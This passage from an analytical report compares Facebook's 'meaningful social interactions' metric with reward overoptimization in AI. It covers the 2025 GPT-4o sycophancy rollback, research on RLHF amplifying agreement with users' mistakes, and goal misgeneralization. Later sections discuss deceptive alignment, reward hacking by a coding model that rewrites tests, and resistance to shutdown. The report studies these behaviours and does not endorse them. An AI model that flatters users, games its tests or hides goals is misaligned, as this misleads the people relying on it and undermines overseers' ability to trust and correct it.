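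For the same reason, fresh data can help only so much. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true reward by an amount proportional to log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also says that updating feedback slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains. Even these gains depend on training each new reward model on judgements about the right thing. If Facebook had collected new data every week on who commented on what, it would have predicted comments better without learning whether the comments did anyone any good.

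### What later experiments changed

The pattern also appears in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the formula that describes the pattern in reinforcement learning fits them too.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of human feedback. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

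√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons people have made and K is the KL divergence. As long as K is the smaller of the two, the gain grows in proportion to d, as it does at the start of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K passes log M, more optimization can't add to the gain and may reduce it. More feedback raises this limit only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by about 40%.

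The experiments by Aouad and colleagues fit their theory well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. But a formula that used log M without the square root reached 0.990 and did slightly better in some tests with noisy labels, so the data don't firmly establish the exact shape of the relationship. A large reward model again took the place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

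The well-known rise and fall in true reward is also not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods such as best-of-n, where the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which behaviours the proxy's errors favour. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, all its scores are wrong, but the highest-scoring answer is still the best one.

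A model trained on legal questions in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have got worse almost immediately. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while the number of correct answers on 84 test questions fell from 42 to 28. By then the KL divergence was only about 0.007, so the model was still very close to where it had started. Developers often limit how far a model can move from its starting point, but a limit loose enough to allow useful learning would hardly have prevented this early decline. After the full run, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

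Researchers usually diagnose overoptimization by looking for a drop in the true reward. *CriticHack* (2026), a robotics paper, describes cases this test misses, in which a robot succeeds at its task more often overall but one kind of failure also becomes more common. This is the finding most relevant to Facebook, because MSI could likewise have raised users' average satisfaction while making the political part of their feeds worse.

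### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, a fault AI researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

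OpenAI trains its chatbots on several weighted reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

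The company blames both the buttons and changes to how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. The company's account gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality "generally looked good". OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users (an A/B test), and those who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

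The measures in OpenAI's A/B test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the company was checking the model partly against the same signal it had just trained the model to raise. OpenAI's account doesn't spell out this weakness. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing. Facebook had a similar problem, because it used predicted MSI to rank posts and judged changes to the ranking partly by total MSI.

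The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to hold back a model based on testers' judgement even when the A/B test results are good.

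### Why approval leads to agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ran a controlled test of the mechanism behind the GPT-4o episode. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

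The reward model gave agreeing answers higher scores on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers ran best-of-n with answers from an ordinary chatbot. On the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, sycophancy increased as n grew. On the others it decreased, because the same optimization selected for corrections. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

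The mathematics shows how a modest preference becomes a strong habit. In the idealized form of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model gives 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. With β = 1, the chatbot will agree

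0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) = 40%

of the time. With β = 3, it will agree 83% of the time. The reward model's preference is the same in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps agreement from rising above its original level. In this example, that change is a penalty of 1 for agreeing with a mistake, which cancels the extra reward for agreeing and brings the rate back to 20%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, since a chatbot can support a false belief by leaving things out. Facebook made a similar correction when it cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero.

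The analysis applies to any trait of an answer, not only agreement, so it also covers hostility in a feed that picks the highest-scoring of n posts. If hostile posts are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, picking by score will show people more of them. Facebook could have checked for this by having people label a sample of posts, without measuring anyone's wellbeing.

In the paper, the researchers also conjecture that agreement with a mistaken belief is likely to seem even better to a rater who holds that belief and asked the question. In much of RLHF, hired raters compare answers to questions that someone else asked, but ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own. MSI was similar in that the people arguing under a post supplied the points that helped it spread, and nobody outside the argument judged whether it was worth having.

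These experiments measure agreement with factual mistakes, which researchers can check against a known answer. They don't measure whether flattered users were worse off, so the evidence on chatbots has the same gap as the evidence on MSI.

### The two cases side by side

| | MSI | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the proxy? | Facebook staff, who set the weights using surveys, experiments and judgement | OpenAI staff, who added users' ratings to other reward signals |
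| What optimized it? | Ranking, product teams, and publishers and parties seeking reach | Reinforcement learning |
| Did anyone measure the target? | No published measurement of wellbeing | Tests of usefulness and safety, but none of sycophancy before launch |
| Who found the failure? | Publishers, political parties and Facebook's own researchers | Some expert testers had doubts before launch; staff confirmed the problem afterwards |
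| How fast did the company respond? | Repeated adjustments, but over two years before it cut back downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Three days to the first fix, and about two more to restore the old version |

Staff at the two companies chose their proxies in much the same way. They gave a weight to something users did, then tested whether the result scored better on the metrics they already tracked.

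The match is weaker on what did the optimizing. OpenAI's training taught the chatbot itself to please people, and the chatbot then wrote the flattering answers. Facebook trained its ranking models to predict what people would do, and a fixed formula used those predictions to rank posts. The models didn't write the attack posts, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that Facebook trained them by rewarding them for MSI. The simulated recommenders that Carvalho trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement are closer to a chatbot in this respect. In Facebook's case, people did what reinforcement learning does in a chatbot. A party's social media team tried different posts, saw which ones got reach, and made more like them.

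That difference also affected how easily each company could undo the damage. OpenAI could remove the new model's behavior by restoring the old model. Facebook could have restored the 2017 weights in a day, but a party that had learned to campaign through attacks would still have known how, and users would have kept the Pages and groups they had joined in the meantime.

Neither company measured its target well. OpenAI describes even its standard evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model is to people, but it had evaluations for many of the qualities it cared about and could add one for sycophancy once it knew to look for it. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes MSI as "an explicit proxy for well-being" and notes that, more than three years after the change, Facebook had published no information on outcomes.

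They also criticize the usual way of fixing recommender systems as reactive, since companies tend to deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread. OpenAI's response was also reactive, but much faster, partly because sycophancy is easy to see. A user who is told that a terrible plan is brilliant can post a screenshot, and an engineer will understand at once what is wrong. A feed that has become somewhat more hostile is harder to recognize, because it looks different to every user and each post may be unobjectionable. Facebook's researchers needed surveys, correlations and interviews with political parties to make their case. But some of them had done so by the end of 2018, so the difficulty of seeing the problem can't explain the whole delay.

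The hardest feature to match is the curve that shows overoptimization. Gao and colleagues could plot a true reward against the proxy and see the true reward rise and then fall. No such curve exists for MSI. Users' wellbeing may have risen a little and then declined as publishers adapted, declined from the start, or barely changed. Without measurements, nobody can say that Facebook overoptimized its metric in the strict sense, even if the complaints about political posts fit the idea.

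Before launch, Facebook ran three tests, each with a different strength of the new scale. If it had also measured the wellbeing of the users in those tests, it would have had points on such a curve.

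## Whether it was a mistake: the company's commercial motives

Facebook's staff did track comments, daily users and revenue, and MSI performed well on those measures. One could therefore object to calling it a failure. Misspecifying an objective means choosing one that differs from what you want, and Facebook wanted engagement and retention, which MSI delivered. On this view, the formula worked, and people who complain about angry feeds are really complaining about Facebook's goals.

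The definition is fair, but it means that the same formula can be wrong for one goal and right for another. MSI was a poor measure of wellbeing regardless of what Facebook wanted. It was a mistake only if people at Facebook were relying on it to improve wellbeing, and no one person's intentions settle whether they were. Zuckerberg set the goal, data scientists chose the weights, the ranking team had to raise total MSI, and an "integrity" team, responsible for the quality and trustworthiness of content, dealt with the results.

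### Why Facebook wanted more comments

According to Facebook (2018), advertising brought in $39.9 billion of the company's $40.7 billion revenue in 2017, or 98%. Advertisers pay to reach people who are using the site, and that year comments, likes and reshares all fell. People's posts about their own lives had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed it. Hagey and Horwitz report that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. The teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", as a data scientist put it in 2020, though they suspected that professionally made content, especially video, was part of the reason.

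Facebook had a commercial reason to want more comments before it had a formula for counting them. In an internal training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

If the employee was right, the objection wrongly assumes that the company had to choose between retention and wellbeing. A company whose users leave when its product harms them can pursue both, and retention is itself a rough proxy for wellbeing. The two do sometimes align. According to a book that Partnership on AI cites, engagement fell at first when YouTube began to penalize clickbait, but it recovered within a few months because people looked for more satisfying videos. But people sometimes stay with products that they would be better off without. A woman who finds her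 feed unpleasant may open it every day because her sister's photos and the parents' group for her son's school are there.

So the wellbeing motive could have been both sincere and commercially convenient. To find out whether wellbeing or commercial interests mattered more to Facebook, we need cases where the two conflicted.

### The hours Facebook gave up

Time spent on the site looks like such a case, since Zuckerberg had said he expected it to fall. The cut of 50 million hours a day came from a separate video change made before MSI launched. In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, he put that cut at roughly 5% of all time on the site. TechSpot's *Facebook made changes that reduced time spent on the platform* cites an estimate that it came to 2.14 minutes per user per day.

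After the 2021 leaks, Zuckerberg defended the company's motives in a post reproduced in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More*. He said Facebook adopted MSI knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and asked whether a company "focused on profits over people" would do that.

The change might have served Facebook's commercial interests even if people spent less time on the site, because some hours there earn more than others. On a 2018 call, Zuckerberg told investors that time spent had "never been" the most important driver of the business. He said people who care about a post will put up with an ad to see it, while people who happen on a viral video are more likely to skip it. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said passive video earned the company less per hour. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said people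 interacting with friends and family view more posts, which gives Facebook more chances to show them ads. She said the company was making the change because it was right for users, but that the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative".

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose Juan spends 20 minutes a day on videos, with an ad every ten minutes, and 20 minutes on other posts, with an ad every two minutes. He sees 2 + 10 = 12 ads a day. After the change, he spends 10 minutes on videos and 24 on other posts, and sees 1 + 12 = 13 ads. He spends 15% less time on the site, but Facebook can sell one more ad a day.

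The drop in hours spent on Facebook is therefore good evidence against the crude charge that the company would do anything for more screen time, but weak evidence that it gave up money. Both of Zuckerberg's statements also suited their audiences, since he had reason to play down the cost when speaking to investors and to stress it when speaking to the public.

The loss of daily users is harder to explain by commercial motives. Wehner told investors that changes to improve quality had contributed to a loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada in the last quarter of 2017. The loss was well under 1% of the users there, and he didn't expect it to continue, but the company had accepted some decline in a measure it cared about a great deal.

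In the same 2021 post, as Marketing-Interactive reports, Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushes angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. But the objection only requires that Facebook tolerated anger as one way of getting profitable comments, which it could do without wanting anyone to be angry. Advertisers' dislike of angry content gives Facebook some reason not to tolerate it, but an advertiser can't check which posts surround its ad in more than a billion personal feeds.

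### What MSI delivered, and for how long

Tests in August 2018 showed that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that "from a business perspective, it worked," and add that time spent on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz describes, MSI increased daily users and revenue in 2018, but also increased time spent looking at News Feed.

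The two accounts of time may both be right. Time on the platform includes everything people do on Facebook, not just what they do in News Feed. If Juan watches his videos in Watch, Facebook's separate section for video, his time on the platform falls from 40 minutes to 34 while his time in the feed rises from 20 to 24. The accounts may also draw on different tests. Neither article gives figures, so we can't tell. If time in the feed did rise, though, Zuckerberg's defence is somewhat weaker, because Wehner had told investors that views of posts in the feed drove growth in the number of ads shown.

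The results were worse in India. In April 2018, Facebook found that relying on MSI was "hurting" the number of daily users of its Android app there. According to the November 2019 note, the company could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos. By the end of September 2018, Facebook had identified 11 countries for what it called a "more balanced strategy" of MSI plus video.

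This is some of the best evidence that retention was the real target. Three months after telling the public that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting, Facebook found that it was losing users because of the healthier feed, and it responded by adding more video. Metz reports the loss of users as the reason for the change and mentions no attempt to find out how they felt. Indian users may still have been better off with the videos, and fewer of them may have opened the app because a feed built around friends' posts didn't suit them.

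By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" (visits to the app) and that better ranking of public content was a "better strategy". The quotation fits two explanations. The easy gains may have run out, so that MSI still supported the existing number of visits but couldn't add any. Or comments may have become a worse sign that people would return, as publishers and political parties learned to provoke comments from people who got nothing out of the argument. The second explanation would be an example of Goodhart's law applied to a commercial target.

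Either way, this weakens the objection, because even a company that cared only about money would have been using a flawed proxy. The count of comments and reactions was only a proxy for retention, as it was for wellbeing. It worked for retention in some countries for about a year, worked badly in others, and then stopped producing growth.

### The fix that Facebook limited

In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented several proposals to Zuckerberg. Facebook was already cutting downstream MSI, the boost for reshare chains, for civic and health posts and in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. One proposal would have extended that cut more widely. Stepanov wrote to colleagues afterwards that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, she said, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with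 MSI impact."

Hagey and Horwitz take this to mean that Zuckerberg put engagement ahead of a cleaner feed. That is the natural reading, but the ranking team had concluded a year earlier that raising MSI no longer led to more visits. If Zuckerberg wanted retention, he would have had reason to reject a fix that lost daily users, but not one that only lowered MSI.

He may have thought that comments kept existing users from leaving, even if more comments wouldn't bring them back more often. One person's comment also gives someone else a reason to open the app. Or he may still have believed that MSI measured something good for users, and so have been weighing less misinformation against fewer meaningful interactions. Another possibility is that the company had judged its teams by MSI for so long that protecting it had become a habit. If so, the refusal was a mistake even by commercial standards.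 Stepanov's summary, as published, doesn't show which explanation is right. It also omits the size of the expected loss and what would have counted as "material".

Her memo still deserves more weight than most of the leaked criticism, because she was describing a briefing she gave to the person who made the decision. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's integrity staff warns that many of the leaked documents are off-the-cuff posts by people who had no part in the decisions they discuss. The published versions hide names and job titles, so readers often can't tell which documents those are.

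The warning applies most clearly to remarks like one employee's comment, under the report on European parties, that the findings from Spain made their "heart cringe". The November 2018 memo on outrage is more substantial because it rests on data. Its author wrote that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did "not appear to be aligned with our mission", and compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term value isn't worth the long-term harm. Part of that argument is commercial too. The memo is good evidence that someone who had studied the problem thought MSI was failing by Facebook's own standards, but it can't show that the people in charge agreed.

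### Three diagnoses

The evidence so far fits at least three accounts of what went wrong. Facebook may have shared its users' goal but chosen the wrong formula for it. It may instead have pursued a goal its users didn't share, using a formula that suited that goal. Or the formula may have suited both Facebook and its users while harming third parties.

These accounts predict different results from a long test of a fix such as Stepanov's.

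| What was wrong | Retention after the fix | Users' wellbeing | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| The company's goal | Falls | Rises | Little change |
| Harm to outsiders | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | Better off |

No such results are public, so the case for each diagnosis has to rest on what people did and wrote.

The launch fits the idea of a wrong formula quite well, because Facebook chose the weights so quickly. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that it had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire. Facebook also made the kind of repairs one would expect if it had found errors in its measure. In 2020, for example, it planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments so that MSI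 would "capture more useful interactions". If a wrong formula was the whole problem, the remedy is better measurement, and Facebook would have had every reason to adopt it.

But bad measurement doesn't explain why the company was so slow to act on warnings it received in 2018. The decision in India and the reply to Stepanov are more consistent with a conflict between the company's goal and its users' interests, as is a July 2020 document about the weight of an angry reaction. Staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5 points, asked the communications department which value was "more externally defendable", and picked zero. Public criticism therefore helped set a number in the formula, regardless of the research on users.

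If the problem is the company's goal, better measurement won't fix it. Facebook could learn exactly how each post affects Juan's wellbeing and still rank posts for return visits. Someone would then have to change the company's incentives or limit its choices. American courts began to do this in 2026, in cases about young people's use of social media.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube from a young age. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* notes that the case concerned how the apps work, not the content that users post. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), this was the first jury to decide that social media apps should count as defective products. The jury found that the companies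 had deliberately built the apps to be addictive. As in the objection, then, a product can be legally defective while doing what its maker wanted.

The verdict is not evidence about MSI, which was a formula for a different app and played no part in the reported findings. The jurors were not unanimous, and Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Meta has since appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

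In August, Meta settled a larger case with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* lists terms including a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, independent audits, and an option for teenagers to set a feed without personalised ranking as their default. The limit applies unless a parent changes it, which matters because only 1.1% of teenage users had turned on Meta's existing voluntary limit, according to an internal document cited at the Los Angeles trial.

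A company that gives up engagement by itself may also lose users to a competitor that doesn't, and the payment terms of Meta's settlement reflect this. Entrepreneur's *How Meta's $17.1 Billion Settlement Will Change Social Media* reports that Meta will pay about $12 billion upfront, and up to $17.1 billion if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar penalties and changes. Meta would then pay more, but the changes would put it at less of a disadvantage.

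A company can also mislead users about its goals. In September, a New Mexico jury considered 29 of Meta's public statements and found 26 misleading, including some about hate speech and misinformation. It rejected claims about Meta's statements on removing harmful content and on fact-checking, according to The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*. The state had argued, among other things, that Facebook let harmful content spread when this helped its profits. A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Meta had already said it would appeal the verdict, and its lawyers argued that the state hadn't shown that the statements harmed anyone, Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, so it didn't test what Facebook told the public about MSI.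 But a rule against misleading statements would apply to a company that promoted a retention metric as a measure of wellbeing.

None of these remedies does much for people who don't use Facebook. If the ranking leads parties to campaign more viciously, a Polish pensioner who has never had an account still has to choose between them and live under whoever wins. A survey of all Facebook's users would not include her. The parties that used these tactics were unhappy too. Those in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning", and many parties worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

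Partnership on AI compares this kind of problem to a ride-hailing app that causes traffic jams for people who never use it, and points to optimization methods that account for everyone affected. Facebook used a cruder method when it curbed reshares in a few countries at risk of violence. To do more, it would need to measure harm to the public, but the experiments on polarization suggest that any such effect is small and hard to detect over a few months. Governments may have to set the limits, though they have their own interests in what people read about politics.

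The 2018 launch looks mostly like a wrong formula, chosen in a hurry by people who had persuaded themselves that what was good for users would be good for business. The company's conduct from then until 2021 looks more like a conflict of goals, because it kept protecting the metric even as it learned more about the downsides. Harm to outsiders is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of it MSI caused.

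### AI developers have customers too

AI developers usually lose when a system hacks its reward. If a coding model learns to rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes, the customer is unhappy, and both the customer and the developer want the problem fixed. Facebook, by contrast, could sell more ads if an argument between strangers brought people back to the site. The commercial objection therefore does separate MSI from AI training for failures like the coding model's.

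A mistake is much harder to tell apart from a commercial motive when people enjoy the failure. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had done well with the users who tried it, and a chatbot that agrees with its customers may well keep more of them. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models can learn a preference for agreement from people's choices, so a developer with no interest in revenue would face the same pressure toward flattery. Sales give a developer an additional reason to leave it in.

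The strength of that reason depends on how the developer makes its money. Suppose, with invented prices, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the developer 1 cent in computing. A subscriber who sends 200 messages leaves the company $18, and one who sends 1,000 leaves it $10. The company wants both to renew but has no reason to prolong their conversations. Now suppose the service is free and ads bring in 3 cents per message. After computing costs, the lighter user earns the company $4 and the heavier one $20. The second company has an incentive much like Facebook's, even if both companies use the same model and the same reward.

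OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts outweigh good results with users. This is nearly the reverse of the rule in Stepanov's memo, under which a loss of MSI could stop a fix. But the GPT-4o update was a fairly easy test, because its fault was so obvious. It would be harder to hold back a model that flatters people only slightly and keeps noticeably more of them subscribed.

Flattery can also harm people other than the user. If a chatbot tells a man that he is right to quit his job that evening, he may click thumbs-up and renew his subscription, but his wife, who depends on his salary, can't rate the advice.

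## What the ranking system lacked: a learned objective

People describe both Facebook's feed and the flattering GPT-4o as AI systems with the wrong objective, but "objective" can mean at least three things in AI research:

- a formula that people write, such as 1 point for a like and 30 for a significant comment
- a reward model, which developers fit to human judgements and then use to score results
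- a *learned objective*, a goal that a trained system has itself come to pursue

A learned objective is part of the system itself, and it can differ from the formula or reward model that developers use to score the system.

### Goals that come out of training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents' only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something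 other than what its reward specified.

The reward was correct, and it was never given for reaching the end of a level. But in training the coin was at the end of the level, so an agent that ran to the right scored as well as one that went for coins. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

A system can show this failure without having anything like a wish. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a large language model ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown quantities, in which the model had to ask the user for each value. They then asked it for 6 + 2. The model replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user told it. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

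Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. They exclude systems that simply break, such as an agent that got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view of its surroundings upside down.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer. A person looked for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Neural networks that classify images are usually not optimizers either. Training has shaped them to make few errors, but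 they don't search for anything when they label a photo.

*Mesa-optimization* occurs when training produces a system that runs its own search ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The standard example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans make plans, but seldom to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy.

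*Risks from Learned Optimization* also separates two problems. *Outer alignment* means getting the training objective to match what the designers want. *Inner alignment* means getting a trained optimizer's objective to match the training objective.

### Where MSI fits

MSI was a formula that people wrote. The trained networks supplied forecasts of what users would do, and a sort did the rest.

By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the feed as a whole was arguably an optimizer, since it searched hundreds of posts for those that scored highest on an explicit formula. But it wasn't a mesa-optimizer, because engineers wrote both the search and the formula, and training produced only the predictions. A network that estimates the chance that Juan will comment on a post does much the same kind of work as one that estimates the chance that a photo contains a dog, and planning seems to be of little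 use in producing a single probability. No published study has looked inside Facebook's networks, so this judgement is based on the task they performed.

The documents also don't describe goal misgeneralization. The networks could fail on unfamiliar material. If a party invents a new style of attack, for example, a network trained on last year's posts may underestimate how many comments it will draw. That would be a forecasting error, and the system would still rank the posts with the highest forecasts first, as the formula specifies. The complaint about MSI was that the system followed the formula even when the result was bad for people.

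In Partnership on AI's reconstruction, a model learned from panel surveys, which would make MSI a reward model instead. The reconstruction rests on Zuckerberg's remarks to investors, which the article calls the only concrete description available. The leaked note is clearly better evidence of what the metric counted, because it came from the staff who set up the metric.

The reconstruction could still be right about some other part of the ranking. Meta says the current feed uses surveys asking whether a post was "worth your time" to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile. Such a model has weaknesses that a fixed formula doesn't have; for example, it may misjudge posts unlike the ones in the survey. But even if the reconstruction were correct in every detail, the system would be forecasting survey answers and sorting posts by the forecasts, with no goal of its own.

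Some of the forecasts in the current feed look further ahead. One estimates how many more comments or replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. Another estimates whether a user's interactions with a Page's post will encourage the person who runs the Page to share more posts that the user will value. The system now takes some account of how publishers respond, but this is well short of planning. To plan, it would have to compare sequences, such as showing Juan one kind of post this week so that he will respond better to another kind next week. Neither Meta's description nor the published accounts of the 2018 system include anything like that.

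### Where the search took place

Optimizing involves trying alternatives and keeping the ones that score well. With MSI, this happened in at least three places, only one of them inside the ranking system.

| Who or what searched | Alternatives | What got kept |
|---|---|---|
| The sort | Posts already waiting for one user | Posts with the highest predicted scores |
| Product teams | Versions of the feed and other features | Versions that did well on MSI and other metrics |
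| Publishers and parties | Posts they could write | Posts that got reach |

The sort could only rank existing posts, so if nobody had written an attack on a political rival, no set of weights could have put one in Juan's feed.

Product teams could raise MSI by provoking arguments without meaning to. Suppose a team tests a notification that tells people when a stranger has replied to their comment, and MSI rises by 2% in the group that gets it. The team has a target to meet, so it launches the feature. If the A/B test measures only total MSI, the team can't tell whether the extra replies are friendly or people are coming back to have the last word.

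Publishers and parties made the discoveries that drew the most complaints.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained finds ways to earn reward without doing the intended task, and no person has to think of them first. If a coding model happens to change a test so that its broken program passes, it receives the reward for a working program, and training makes it more likely to do so again. Developers may then have to read many outputs to find out what the model has learned.

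Facebook could find out more easily, because its researchers could ask the European parties that had found the exploit. A developer can also ask a language model to explain its behaviour, but has less reason to trust the explanation.

### What the case can't illustrate

If MSI had been a perfect measure of wellbeing, ranking by it would have improved wellbeing to the extent that the forecasts were accurate. The CoinRun agent was trained on a perfect measure of success and still ran past the coin. MSI can therefore illustrate a badly chosen objective, which is a failure of outer alignment, but not a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on.

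The Facebook case also can't illustrate a system that hides a learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possibility they call *deceptive alignment*, in which a trained system pursues its training objective only as a means to some other goal. It might score well throughout training and behave differently afterwards. Such a system would need goals of its own and some understanding of its training, and the published documents contain no evidence that Facebook's feed had either.

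The ranking system also did not resist correction. Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down. Facebook's system used whatever weights staff gave it. If they set the weight of an angry reaction to zero, angry reactions added nothing to a post's score. Partnership on AI makes the general point that people supervise these systems and are "free to change the objective function as needed". The software allowed this, though an engineer at Facebook who wanted to change the formula still needed approval. When corrections took years, it was because people had to notice the problem, agree that it was one and accept the drawbacks of fixing it.

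MSI is not evidence for or against the claim that advanced AI will resist correction, because the ranking system had no goals to defend.

### Recommenders that change their users

One objection is that this account describes an old-fashioned recommender. Facebook's models predicted what Juan would do with each post. A company could use reinforcement learning to train a recommender to maximize total engagement over weeks or months, and such a system could increase that total by changing Juan.

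Suppose, with invented numbers, that one slot in Juan's feed can hold either a dog photo or a political post each day. Dog photos earn an average of 0.6 points a day. Political posts earn only 0.3 a day in the first week, but that week makes Juan angrier about politics, and they earn 1.5 a day from then on. Over four weeks, the dog photos earn 28 × 0.6 = 16.8 points and the political posts earn (7 × 0.3) + (21 × 1.5) = 33.6. A system that maximizes only today's points will show him a dog photo every day, and he won't become angrier about politics. A system trained on the four-week total would earn more points by showing him political posts from the start.

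Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this idea on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They designed the simulation so that users became more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, if their tastes moved towards 80 degrees or, even more, towards 270.

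A recommender trained only for immediate engagement earned a total of 5.71. One trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement earned 7.49, 31% more, and drove users' tastes strongly away from their starting point and towards a single region of the circle. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the short-term recommender earned 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08. The long-term recommender had made its users easy to please with things they would not originally have wanted.

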